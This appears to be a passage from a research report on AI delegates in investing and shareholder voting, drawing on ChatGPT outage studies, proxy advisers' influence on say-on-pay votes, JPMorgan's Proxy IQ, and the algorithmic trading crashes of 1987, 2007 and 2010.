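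Small investors also use AI in different ways. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, used a detector to find AI-written posts on two investment sites. On Seeking Alpha, where editors review articles, very optimistic AI-written articles preceded returns about 0.35% higher over the next week, with no later reversal. On WallStreetBets, a lightly moderated Reddit forum, AI-written posts tended to follow surges in retail buying and preceded higher volatility. AI may not have caused these differences, since writers may choose it for different kinds of shares. Even so, an average across all small investors would hide the differences.

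The Buffalo study finds that AI affects trading on good news more than trading on bad news, whereas He's evidence for overreaction comes from selling. Researchers also still disagree about whether smaller price effects during outages are beneficial or harmful. They could help settle this by checking whether prices take longer to reach their eventual level after news that arrives during an outage. The slower adjustment in the variance-ratio test favours Cheng, Lin and Zhao's reading, though it doesn't rule out shared mistakes as well.

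Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 interrupted access for longer than the outages did. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues) found that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies, so the ban removed some research as well as some shared advice. A study by Omri Even-Tov and colleagues, summarized by He, found that without ChatGPT, the holdings within investors' portfolios became more correlated and the portfolios more volatile. ChatGPT may therefore help each person spread their money across different shares while leading many people to choose the same mix.

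### Who asked, who switched and who placed the trade

None of the outage studies can link what a person asked ChatGPT to a trade they made. A person who stopped trading when ChatGPT failed may have wanted a recommendation, a summary of a company's accounts or help with a spreadsheet, and these uses would affect independent judgement very differently. Frank Ecker and colleagues did obtain records of users' queries from an AI platform. CUHK Business School quotes one of the researchers as saying that AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment", and that investors who act on its answers could push prices further. If AI does echo existing sentiment, some of the agreement among ChatGPT's users would have existed without it.

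Investors could also switch to another assistant during an outage, which would make the measured effect smaller than the full effect of AI. He therefore treats the estimates as a lower bound. That is right only if other sources of error are small, and unusual comparison days could have made the estimates too large. Switching also makes the results on shared trading harder to interpret. If half of ChatGPT's users moved to Gemini, their trades might become less alike simply because they were using two assistants instead of one.

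*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) presents a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers in 2025 and 2026. Researchers studying how users switch between providers can use it to check which alternatives were working during an outage. The paper also shows that an outage's effect depends on what people use AI for. It examines automated traders on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, where public records show both new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, about a third fewer operators released new programs. Programs already in use kept making arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences between markets, at almost exactly their normal rate.

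AI models had probably helped write many of those programs, but the programs did not need a model to run. If the same model had given them all the same flaw, they would have kept making the same mistake while the model was offline. An outage study would have found no change in trading and could have missed their dependence on the model.

The ChatGPT studies of 2023 and 2024 cover people who mostly took advice and then placed their own trades, so they could ignore the advice, delay or forget. Robinhood's agents can place orders themselves, so if the model behind them fails, their trading stops at once, whether or not their owners have an opinion. A fall in volume would then show how much trading people had delegated, but not whether the agents had been adding information or repeating the same error.

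## The record of proxy advisers in shareholder votes

Robinhood's agents have been trading for only a few months, but fund managers have delegated votes on a large scale for more than twenty years. Most take advice from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) or Glass Lewis, which together have more than 90% of the market for proxy advice, according to Hall's *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. Thousands of voters take their default vote from these two providers, much as users of AI delegates might. Researchers can compare the advice with real votes, so this record is better evidence than an experiment of how far a shared provider can change results.

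### How funds came to rely on two firms

In 1988 the US Department of Labor wrote, in what lawyers call the Avon letter, that managing a pension plan's shares includes voting them, and that managers must do so for the exclusive benefit of the plan's members. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a similar rule for investment advisers in 2003. Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees fund managers, describes in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026) how this duty grew into a near-universal policy of voting on everything.

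The 2003 rule also gave managers a reason to use an outside adviser, because they could show that a vote was free of conflicts of interest by following a policy set in advance and based on an independent third party's recommendations. Daly concedes that the SEC's past actions may have led managers to treat proxy advice as legal protection. Daly is a critic of the advisers and accuses them of imposing their social and political views on companies, but *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, 2015) traces managers' reliance on them to the same mix of regulation and cost.

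In a 2013 draft of that paper, Larcker and colleagues report that the average company's ballot grew from 6.5 items in 2003 to 9.5 in 2011. A fund with shares in 2,000 companies would have had to make about 19,000 decisions that year. Researching any one of them rarely pays. If a fund owned 0.1% of a company and a better decision would add $1 million to the company's value, the fund would gain $1,000, and only if its vote decided the result.

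The behaviour of investors who have no duty to vote suggests what investors did before they relied on proxy advisers. *Optional Shareholder Voting* (Iliev and Lowry, 2026) studies institutional managers without this duty, including hedge funds, activists and managers of private wealth. Only 44% of them vote on executives' pay. Those with small positions tend to abstain or side with management, whereas mutual funds tend to follow ISS. Those with large positions use their votes to monitor companies more closely.

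Hedge funds and mutual funds differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that many small holders would not have done research even without advisers. The crowding-out of research in Malenko and Malenko's model would therefore mostly affect larger holders.

### How robo-voting works

A fund's ballots arrive on an electronic voting platform, usually one run by ISS, Glass Lewis or Broadridge. The platform fills in a vote on each item according to the recommendations the fund subscribes to. If the fund has turned on automatic submission, the platform then casts those votes. This practice, called robo-voting, amounts to standing authority to vote for the fund. A fund can also read the ballot, agree with the adviser and submit the same votes by hand, so no one can tell from the votes alone whether the fund considered them.

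Iliev and Lowry found in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (2015) that over a quarter of mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS. In a draft, Larcker and colleagues name several managers that voted with ISS more than 99% of the time, including Dimensional Fund Advisors and Nuveen Asset Management.

Iliev and Lowry found that funds relied less on the proxy adviser ISS when research cost them less or benefited them more. The funds that relied less on ISS also earned higher risk-adjusted returns, though this may be because skilled managers both choose better shares and read ballots more carefully. ISS had less influence on vote results at companies whose shares these funds held.

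Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) measured attention more directly in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, using Glass Lewis records from 2011 to 2017 that show which votes its platform submitted automatically and which someone submitted by hand. Funds were much more likely to vote by hand when a meeting included a fight for board seats or when an adviser opposed management. Manual voting rose sharply with a company's first contentious event. Funds that use robo-voting can therefore still pay attention to the meetings that matter most, if something alerts them.

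### A cutoff that moved votes

In a "say-on-pay" vote, shareholders approve or reject executives' pay, although the result doesn't bind the board. Most large American companies have had to hold these votes since 2011. Across 2,020 such votes in 2010 and 2011, average support was 93.2% when the proxy adviser ISS recommended voting in favour and 68.9% when it recommended voting against. ISS and the shareholders may have independently objected to the same bad pay packages, so the gap doesn't prove that ISS influenced the votes.

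Malenko and Shen (2018) explain how they separated the two in a letter to the SEC that enclosed their 2016 paper *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*. ISS then screened companies by total shareholder return, which combines share price changes and dividends. If a company's return was below its industry's median over both one year and three years, ISS examined its pay practices in depth. Other companies usually got a favourable recommendation without this review.

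A company just below the cutoff was much like one just above it, but more likely to receive a negative recommendation. Among companies within ten points of the cutoff, the chance of one was about 20 percentage points higher just below the line, and average support was about 5 points lower. If the extra negative recommendations caused the whole fall in support, each must have cost

5 / 0.20 = 25 percentage points

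Malenko and Shen's main estimates are nearly the same. They use a narrower band around the cutoff, where the chance of a negative recommendation rose from 10% to 25%.

They also checked whether investors were applying the cutoff themselves. Support for directors at the same companies in the same years did not jump at the cutoff, and neither did support for pay in 2012, after ISS had dropped the rule. Glass Lewis's recommendations on pay didn't jump there either, so the effect came from ISS alone.

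The narrow band contained only 403 companies, and the cutoff predicted ISS's recommendations there less strongly than statisticians normally want. In a test that accounts for this, the 25-point effect is significant only at the 10% level. In wider bands, the cutoff predicts recommendations strongly enough and the estimates are similar, which makes the result more credible. The result applies most directly to pay votes at companies near the cutoff.

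The effect was 41 points at companies with dispersed institutional ownership and 21 points where a few institutions held larger stakes. This fits the idea that shareholders with little to gain from research rely on ISS most.

In the earlier model of 1,001 voters, a bloc of 200 decided almost every ballot because the other voters were nearly evenly divided. The proxy adviser ISS moved a larger share of the votes but seldom decided a result, because few shareholders would otherwise have opposed the pay packages. Shareholders approved all 1,764 packages that ISS supported and rejected only 29 of the 256 it opposed.

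But boards respond even when opposition is well below the level needed to defeat a proposal. Malenko and Shen cite research finding that about 80% of British companies with more than 20% opposition removed controversial pay terms. Over 70% of American companies with at least 30% opposition changed their pay policies. A 25-point swing is enough to take a company from almost no opposition to that level.

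### Do advisers lead investors or follow them?

ISS has replied to its critics that its policies reflect "principles and approaches which are shared by many investors". The cutoff study is evidence against one version of this argument, that investors independently disliked the same pay packages as ISS. Such investors would have had no reason to vote differently on companies just above and just below an industry median calculated on the last day of a quarter.

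The study can't rule out that funds hire ISS because they agree with its principles, and would have voted the same way if they had read every ballot. Even a delegate that perfectly follows an investor's wishes changes the result if the investor would otherwise have voted without reading the ballot. The 25 points therefore measure how much investors rely on ISS and don't show how far its advice moves their votes from what they want.

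The cutoff still meant that a company just above it could avoid the in-depth review despite having the same pay practices as one just below it. Funds that followed ISS would then treat the two companies differently, which clients probably didn't intend, because of how ISS had allocated its analysts' time. An AI provider could cause similar differences by changing which proposals its delegates examine closely.

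Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, studied uncontested director elections and found that ISS was the most powerful of four advisers. According to Malenko and Shen, the 2010 paper estimated ISS's effect at only 6 to 10 percentage points. Because institutions might have agreed with ISS anyway, Choi, Fisch and Kahan used individual investors' votes to estimate how institutions would have voted without ISS.

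Larcker and Tayan (2024), in *Seven Questions about Proxy Advisors*, cite a study in which ISS's opposition was associated with a 51% difference in support among institutional investors but only 2% among retail investors. Part of that gap is probably due to ISS's influence, but retail investors also tend to side with management for reasons of their own, so their votes are an uncertain baseline for measuring that influence. Larcker and Tayan conclude that recommendations influence votes, but that the size of the effect is not established.

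Iliev and Lowry found that the funds with the least reason to do research agreed with ISS most often. This suggests that convenience plays a part, because if funds agreed with ISS only because they shared its opinions, the cost of research should make no difference to how often they agreed.

Malenko and Shen's causal estimate almost equals the simple gap between votes with and without ISS's support. If shareholders' own research had often led them to the same conclusions as ISS, the simple gap would have been larger. Malenko and Shen infer that either few shareholders voted on their own research, or their research was largely unrelated to ISS's advice. The second possibility is better for the vote as a whole, because shareholders' independent research could offset ISS's mistakes.

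### Custom advice and shared facts

Most of this research assumes that an adviser gives all its clients the same recommendation, but Hu and colleagues found that about 80% of the funds using Glass Lewis's platform had a custom policy. These funds agree on rules that reflect their views before the voting season, and Glass Lewis applies the rules to each proposal. ISS has said that custom policies governed about 86% of the shares it processed for voting in 2022.

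Custom recommendations differed from Glass Lewis's standard ones on more than 20% of ballots, and more often on ballots with environmental, social or governance proposals. On some of these subjects, up to half of the votes automatically submitted for funds with custom policies differed from the standard advice. This makes Iliev and Lowry's results harder to interpret, because a fund that often disagrees with the standard advice may be voting automatically under its custom policy rather than doing research.

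How much independence customisation preserves depends on what differs between clients. In Hu and colleagues' model, the value to a fund of approving a proposal is proportional to

X + βY

Here X is the part of the proposal's value common to all shareholders, Y is a feature that matters because of the fund's views, and β is the strength of those views. In a director's election, X might depend on whether the director is too busy with other boards, and Y on how well the board oversees environmental risks. Two funds with different values of β may vote differently on the same director. But if the adviser miscounts the director's other jobs, it gives both funds the same wrong information about X.

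Custom policies therefore make votes follow investors' preferences more closely, but errors of fact remain correlated, as in the flood-barrier vote, where delegates had different thresholds but relied on the same estimate. The extent of customisation also varies, and Glass Lewis classes some policies as "low" customisation, meaning they make a few changes to its standard policy.

Custom policies had two opposite effects on research. Within the same family of funds, those with custom policies were less likely to vote by hand. But they responded more strongly to contentious meetings, and they cast a larger share of their manual votes at such meetings than other funds that voted by hand equally often. This may be because they see both sets of recommendations, and a disagreement between the two can prompt them to look more closely. Voting by hand is only an indirect measure of attention, and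 the records of which funds had custom policies date from 2022, several years after the votes.

### Companies that redesign pay before the vote

Because advisers publish many of their standards, a company can change its plans before receiving a bad recommendation. It can also change them afterward. In March 2011 Disney argued that its shareholders should ignore ISS's opposition to its executives' pay. About two weeks later Disney removed the pay feature ISS had objected to, and ISS changed its recommendation the same day.

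Larcker and colleagues studied 2,008 companies facing their first mandatory pay votes in 2011. Companies were more likely to bring pay into line with proxy advisers' known policies if they would otherwise have expected a negative recommendation and if ISS could influence many of their shareholders' votes. In a separate 2012 survey, over 70% of directors and executives said that the advisers' policies or guidance had influenced their pay programmes.

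On the day companies announced changes that matched the advisers' policies, their risk-adjusted share returns were 0.44 percentage points lower than those of companies announcing unrelated pay changes. For a company worth $5 billion, the difference is $22 million. If the advisers were only passing on what shareholders wanted, following their policies should not have disappointed investors.

Investors may also have inferred something else from the announcement, such as that the board expected trouble in the coming vote. Larcker and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible. Their own explanation is that funds pay advisers too little to cover research into each company, so advisers apply simple rules that suit some companies badly.

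Pressure from ISS can also have good effects. When shareholder support for executive pay falls below a certain level, ISS reviews how the board has responded to its shareholders. *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement* compares companies on either side of that level. Companies subject to the review quickly began to consult shareholders more, and shareholders appeared to value this. A shared adviser may be better at getting boards to listen to shareholders than at designing executive pay.

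AI delegates could give companies more scope to adapt. A board can read ISS's guidelines but has to wait for its recommendation. If shareholders delegated their votes to a widely available model, the board could test pay plans on it in advance, and campaigners could test the wording of their proposals.

### Consulting and competition

Advisers can also have conflicts of interest. ISS sells consulting to companies as well as voting advice to their shareholders. It may therefore have a reason to be lenient towards companies that buy its consulting, or to set demanding standards so that companies will pay for help meeting them.

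Egan-Jones' *Do shareholders have a say on say-on-pay?* suggests that consulting work may be one reason the two larger proxy advisers oppose executive pay less often than Egan-Jones does. Under its two most popular policies, Egan-Jones opposed pay at more than 30% of S&P 500 companies in 2024. But Egan-Jones competes with both advisers for clients, and a stricter view of pay would produce the same difference even if its rivals had no conflict of interest.

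Better evidence comes from a 2018 study by Tao Li, which found that ISS became less favourable to management after Glass Lewis entered the market. This suggests that ISS had been too lenient, and that clients' ability to compare its advice with a rival's helped to correct this.

A 2021 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that activists can sway corporate elections by gaining control of ISS's recommendations, because many passive funds follow them mechanically. Clients would have difficulty detecting such influence because, according to the Manhattan Institute, the leading advisers don't disclose how they develop their guidelines or publish tests showing that their recommendations are accurate.

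### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management business, which manages more than $7 trillion for clients, cut ties with ISS and Glass Lewis. Fortune (2026) reported that the business would rely solely on an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ, and noted that President Trump had ordered an investigation of proxy advisers shortly before. The platform covers votes at American companies, so it applies to only part of the $7 trillion.

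Public information about the design of JPMorgan's Proxy IQ comes mainly from a company memo. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, Proxy IQ manages the votes, analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* adds that Proxy IQ runs on Spectrum, the firm's investment data platform. A spokesperson told Banking Dive that JPMorgan would complete the change in the first quarter of 2026.

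If portfolio managers make the final decisions, Proxy IQ is an assistant that recommends votes, and it could bring more information into the vote. These managers study companies to decide which shares to buy and sell, but they are often left out of voting. Larcker and colleagues' draft cites Fidelity, whose policy in 2010 left many routine votes to a separate group and did not explicitly provide for portfolio managers' views. However, a manager who approves thousands of recommendations without reading them adds no information to the vote.

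These accounts don't specify which model Proxy IQ uses, who writes its instructions or how often portfolio managers overrule it. JPMorgan presumably writes the instructions, which would move control of the default vote from an outside adviser to JPMorgan but give no more say to the investors whose money it manages.

Proxy IQ could add a separate judgement to shareholder votes, since JPMorgan no longer takes its default from the same two firms as other managers. How separate that judgement is will depend on the tool's instructions and data. ISS has influenced past voting results, so a model that learned from them might reproduce that influence, and Hall's replica of ISS showed how easily a model can imitate an adviser. If other managers build similar tools on the same few models, their errors may become correlated again.

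### Glass Lewis without a house view

Glass Lewis will stop issuing a single standard recommendation on each proposal from the 2027 voting season and give only advice tailored to clients, according to Ahmed in *Glass Lewis to Move Away From a Single House View*.

Glass Lewis' *Custom Policies to Advance Your Stewardship Goals* describes how the firm maintains a client's custom voting policy. After the client approves the policy, Glass Lewis activates it on the voting platform, audits a selection of the recommendations for accuracy and reviews the guidelines every year. These steps check whether Glass Lewis has applied the client's rules correctly, but they don't make the facts behind the recommendations any more independent.

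Clients that don't want to write their own rules can choose a ready-made policy. The funds in Hu and colleagues' data used five of these policies, including one for Catholic investors and one for public pension funds. These funds held strong views and mostly submitted their votes automatically. Ready-made policies give investors more choice, but however many funds choose among these five, they follow only five sets of rules.

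When Glass Lewis ends its standard recommendation, funds will no longer be able to compare it with their custom advice. In Hu and colleagues' model, that comparison is a useful warning that a proposal needs attention. Outsiders may also find it harder to study Glass Lewis's influence. Mondaq's *Glass Lewis Abandons Benchmark Voting Policies* says that recommendations on individual companies may become less visible to the public, because it is unclear what Glass Lewis will publish.

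### Standing instructions to follow the board

Companies now offer individual shareholders a form of automatic voting too. Shareholders who enrol give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends at every meeting. Hunter reports in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (2026) that retail investors vote about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 77% for institutions.

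In September 2025, ExxonMobil became the first company to obtain a letter from SEC staff clearing the way for such a programme. Goldman Sachs and Tesla received theirs a year later, and the staff said other companies could rely on Tesla's letter if they ran their programmes the same way. Goldman's shareholders can still change their vote on a particular proposal or leave the programme. Tesla's shareholders can enrol at any time of year, and the company envisages online hubs where investors could join several companies' programmes at once.

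Tesla's programme has exceptions for contested director elections and certain transactions, according to EconoTimes' *As You Sow Presses Robinhood To Expand Proxy Voting Choices*. Investors can enrol after voting through platforms including the one Robinhood's customers use.

Goldman's 2025 vote on $80 million in retention bonuses for two executives shows what such a programme could change. Roughly 50% of all shares backed the board, 25% opposed it and 25% weren't voted. If a third of the unvoted shares had been in a programme that followed the board, support would have risen from 67% to 70% of votes cast, without any shareholder having to form an opinion about the bonuses. Under ISS guidelines that Malenko and Shen quote, ISS may recommend votes against directors if support is below 70% and the board responds inadequately.

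Supporters say the programmes bring in shareholders who otherwise wouldn't vote. James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, called the approved design "blatantly one-sided" and argued that investors should be able to set standing instructions based on their own priorities, such as limits on pay. SEC staff said on 8 October that companies don't have to offer alternatives, but that a programme could, subject to some conditions, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. That might allow for AI delegates. Few shareholders used these programmes in 2026, so their effect on vote results is still unknown.

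As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group, has filed a resolution asking Robinhood to consider letting customers use independent voting services. The group has an interest in the outcome because it runs a service that recommends votes, which investors can accept, change or reject. Robinhood's customers can already choose an AI model to trade for them, but they vote through a single platform.

### Who sets the default

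The table compares what happens when the voter does nothing further. Any of these voters can add a separate judgement by stepping in.

| Arrangement | Who sets the default vote | Separate judgements that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-voting on standard advice | The adviser | One for each adviser |
| Tailored custom policy | The fund, using the adviser's research | Many on values, few on facts |
| Ready-made policy | The adviser writes it and the investor picks it | One set of rules for each policy, with shared facts |
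| Proxy IQ | Apparently JPMorgan | One for the whole firm, unless portfolio managers overrule it |
| Programme that follows the board | The company's board | None beyond the board's own |

A programme that follows the board preserves the least independence, because shareholders vote partly to check the board and can't catch its mistakes by copying its recommendations. Robo-voting on ISS's advice at least adds a second opinion.

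This matters more when the automatic voters agree with one another. Suppose 25% of votes follow an adviser and 15% follow the board. If both back a proposal, its opponents need more than 83% of the remaining votes to defeat it. If the adviser opposes the proposal, opponents need only about 42% of the remaining votes, so the shareholders who judge for themselves are much more likely to decide the result.

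## The record of algorithmic trading

Trading programs affect one another through prices, unlike shareholders who follow the same proxy adviser. Programs that were similar to one another worsened sudden market falls in 1987, 2007 and 2010, but made prices more accurate in currency markets.

### Rules that sell as prices fall

Portfolio insurance was a trading rule, not an insurance policy. A pension fund that used it sold shares as the market fell and bought as it rose, so that its losses would stop near a chosen floor. A simplified version of the rule is

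value of shares held = 3 × (value of portfolio − floor)

Suppose a fund has $100 million and a floor of $80 million. It holds $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If share prices fall 10%, its shares are worth $54 million and the whole portfolio $94 million. The rule then allows only $42 million in shares, so the fund must sell $12 million. If prices fall another 10%, it must sell another $8.4 million.

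The insurers' real models were more complicated, but a typical one also called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for President Reagan. The strategy covered $60–90 billion of shares, roughly 2–3% of the American market. Pension funds that adopted it typically increased their shareholdings because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

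The fall began on Wednesday 14 October 1987, after news of a large trade deficit and of a bill to end tax benefits for financing takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. Under their models, portfolio insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that more sales were coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

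On Monday 19 October the insurers sold from the opening. They mostly sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. Arbitrageurs spread the selling to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling the underlying shares. One institution sold thirteen batches of shares worth almost $100 million each. After about 2 p.m., delays in the stock exchange's order system drove away many arbitrageurs, who had been the main buyers of the futures. The Dow Jones index of large companies ended the day down 22.6%, and futures on the broader S&P 500 index fell 29%.

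Portfolio insurers sold almost $6 billion of shares and futures that day, about a seventh of all trading in the two markets. The stock exchange's specialists, the dealers responsible for orderly trading, started the day with at most $3 billion of buying power. The task force wrote of an "illusion of liquidity". Each investor could sell easily on a normal day and had planned as if the others would not be selling too.

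How much of the crash the insurers caused is still in dispute. Carlson (2007), an economist at the Federal Reserve, points out in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that many other institutions were also selling. London's share index had also fallen 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. In its final report, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), which regulates futures, rejected the idea of a downward spiral between insurers and arbitrageurs. It argued that such a spiral would explain only a brief, limited realignment of share and futures prices, and that this realignment resulted from a general fall in what investors thought shares were worth.

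Tuesday's trading offers some evidence against the CFTC's view. At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading, which cut most of the insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The halt also removed the alarming futures prices from traders' screens, among other effects, so the insurers' absence may not account for the whole rise. The insurers probably made a serious fall much faster, but their selling doesn't explain why investors wanted to sell in the first place.

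### Funds that held the same shares

In August 2007, quantitative funds, which choose shares with statistical models, lost money because they held similar positions. Many of these funds buy the shares their models favour and sell short the ones they don't, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. This protects a fund when the whole market falls, but not when other funds with similar models close the same positions. Their sales lower the price of the shares it owns, and their purchases raise the price of the shares it has sold short.

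In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suggest that a large fund or bank trading desk had to close a portfolio quickly in the week of 6 August, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral, and that its trades caused losses at funds with similar positions. In a later paper, they used transaction data to work out when the forced sales took place. A small one ran from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and a larger one from the opening to 1 p.m. on 6 August. From 8 August, traders who normally took the other side of such orders temporarily withdrew their money.

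Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy that bought the previous day's losing shares and sold short the winners. It lost about 7% from 7 to 9 August and regained about 6% on 10 August. The quick rebound suggests that forced trades, not bad news about the companies, moved the prices.

Borrowing made these losses far more dangerous. With positions worth eight times its own capital, the simulated fund would have lost about a quarter of that capital in three days. It would also have had to sell shares that were falling and buy back shares that were rising, pushing prices further against itself. Suppose a fund with $10 million of its own money owns $40 million of shares and is short another $40 million. If the shares it owns fall 1% and the ones it is short rise 1%, it loses $800,000. To get back to eight times its capital, it must close $6.4 million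 of its positions, or 8%. Those trades cause losses at other funds with the same holdings, which then have to close positions too.

The simulated strategy normally steadies prices, because it buys what others have just sold. But when funds using similar strategies had to cut their positions because of their borrowing, they added to the pressure on prices. Funds that cut back on Thursday missed much of Friday's recovery. This account is a hypothesis, since Khandani and Lo did not identify the first seller, but it explains the speed of the losses and the rebound.

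### A seller that ignored the price

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, worries about European government debt had pushed American shares down. Standing buy orders for the E-mini, the most traded index future, had fallen by more than half since that morning, to about $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall.

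The SEC and the CFTC later reconstructed what followed in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version. The fund group used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The group had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using people as well as programs that factored in price and time. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

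High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell many times a second, bought some of the first contracts the program sold and soon began reselling them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, and the program responded by selling faster. If resales of the same contracts raise volume from 20,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, a program of this kind doubles its sales from 1,800 to 3,600 a minute, even though there are no new buyers.

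The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes to 2:45 p.m. Over 14 seconds soon afterwards, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell another 1.7% within about 15 seconds, and standing buy orders shrank to $58 million, under 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the original program was still selling.

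Many dealers' systems were set to pause automatically after sharp price moves, and when they did, the buy orders for some individual shares disappeared. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny. Pausing can be prudent for one dealer, but it can leave a market without buyers if all the dealers do it at the same time.

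In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined whether the high-frequency traders had behaved unusually, using records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out accounts that traded heavily but held little at the end of the day, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the relationship between their trading and price changes stayed the same during the crash.

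The fund group wanted to sell almost 19 times as many contracts as these traders were ever willing to hold. The traders had also bought small amounts and quickly resold them on the previous three days without causing a crash, so a study of only calm days could have missed the danger. But Kirilenko and colleagues studied only one market, and describing what the traders did doesn't show how far prices would have fallen if they had been absent.

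### Similar algorithms that improved prices

*Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) provides the main evidence that correlated trading can be harmless or even useful. It studies trading between euros, dollars and yen from September 2003 to December 2007, when algorithmic trading became a major part of those markets.

To measure how alike the computers' strategies were, they looked at who traded with whom. Every trade has a maker, who posts a price, and a taker, who accepts it. Since each can be a human (H) or a computer (C), there are four kinds of trade, as Chaboud and colleagues set out in a 2012 presentation. If the maker comes first in each pair of letters, the test compares two ratios of trading volume:

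R = (HC / CC) / (HH / CH)

If makers and takers meet at random, R is 1. Suppose computers are the makers in 40% of trading and the takers in 50%. Random meetings would then make 20% of all trading computer-to-computer. But if the computers all want to buy euros at once, they can't buy from each other and must buy from people. If computer-to-computer trading is only 15%, then 35% of trading has a human maker and a computer taker (HC), 25% has a computer maker and a human taker (CH), and 25% is between humans (HH). R is then about 2.3.

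Chaboud and colleagues found that computers traded with each other less than chance would predict. In a 2009 version of the paper, they concluded that the computers' strategies were less diverse than people's, but found no evident link between algorithmic trading and higher volatility. The comparison with chance can't show whether the programs copied one another, used the same data or had similar designs.

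Prices became more efficient in two ways. First, gaps between the three exchange rates became rarer. If a euro costs $1.30 and a dollar costs 110 yen, a euro should cost 143 yen. If someone will pay 143.5, a trader can buy euros with yen by way of dollars and sell them at a profit. Computers can do this faster than people, and all those that spot the gap will make the same trades, which close it. These trades are correlated because they correct the same mistake. Second, price changes over very short periods became harder to predict from earlier ones. Chaboud and colleagues credit this more to computers that posted prices than to those that accepted them.

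They add that the correlation did not seem to harm the market, "at least not on average". Twenty bad minutes have almost no effect on a four-year average, so the flash crash would barely change the results of a similar study of American shares.

### When a fall feeds on itself

A simple calculation shows what separates the harmful cases. Suppose a 1% fall in price triggers automatic sales that push the price down by a further k%. Those sales trigger more, and the total fall is

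1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, a 1% fall grows to 2%. If k is 0.9, it grows to 10%, and if k is 1 or more, the fall continues until the programs run out of things to sell or new buyers arrive. If the programs buy after a fall, k is negative and they make the fall smaller. The currency traders who closed price gaps did something similar, which is why their correlation did no visible harm.

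Shared holdings raise k because more investors sell the same assets. Borrowed money raises it because losses force borrowers to sell. A lack of buyers raises it because each sale moves the price further. The common trigger causes the first fall in price, or makes everyone sell at the same time.

| | October 1987 | August 2007 | May 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared holdings | Broad share portfolios | The same selected shares | Not needed, as one seller was large enough |
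| Borrowed money | Not essential to the selling rule | Central | Not central |
| Common trigger | Falling prices | Losses on shared positions | Rising volume for the seller, falling prices for dealers |
| Buyers | Specialists overwhelmed | Some withdrew from 8 August | Almost none for a few seconds |

All three episodes had a common trigger and a shortage of buyers, but not all of them needed shared holdings or borrowed money. Borrowing was decisive in 2007, but a rule to sell after prices fall can have the same effect without debt, as portfolio insurance did in 1987. Lenders still made that crash worse. Carlson reports that demands for extra collateral on futures were about ten times their usual size, which left some traders with less money to buy.

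According to Carlson, the SEC noted that other investors in 1987 could not judge how much selling the portfolio insurers' models still required, which may have discouraged them from buying. If they had known that a sale came from a fixed rule and not from bad news, more of them might have seen the low price as a bargain.

### What applies to small accounts run by AI delegates

The accounts that AI delegates run today are too small to repeat the 1987 crash. Robinhood's agent accounts held just over $250 million in October 2026. Portfolio insurance covered 2–3% of all American shares in 1987, and the same percentage of today's market would be worth more than a thousand times what those accounts held. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the more than 6,000 smallest E-mini accounts together made up less than 1% of volume.

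A small company's share price is easier to move. Suppose 20,000 accounts each hold $150 of such a company's shares, their delegates all have instructions to sell after a 3% fall, and each $1 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. A 3% fall would then trigger $3 million of sales and a further 3% fall. So many accounts could plausibly hold the same shares, because customers may ask the same model to invest in the same theme, and even rival models often recommend the same popular shares.

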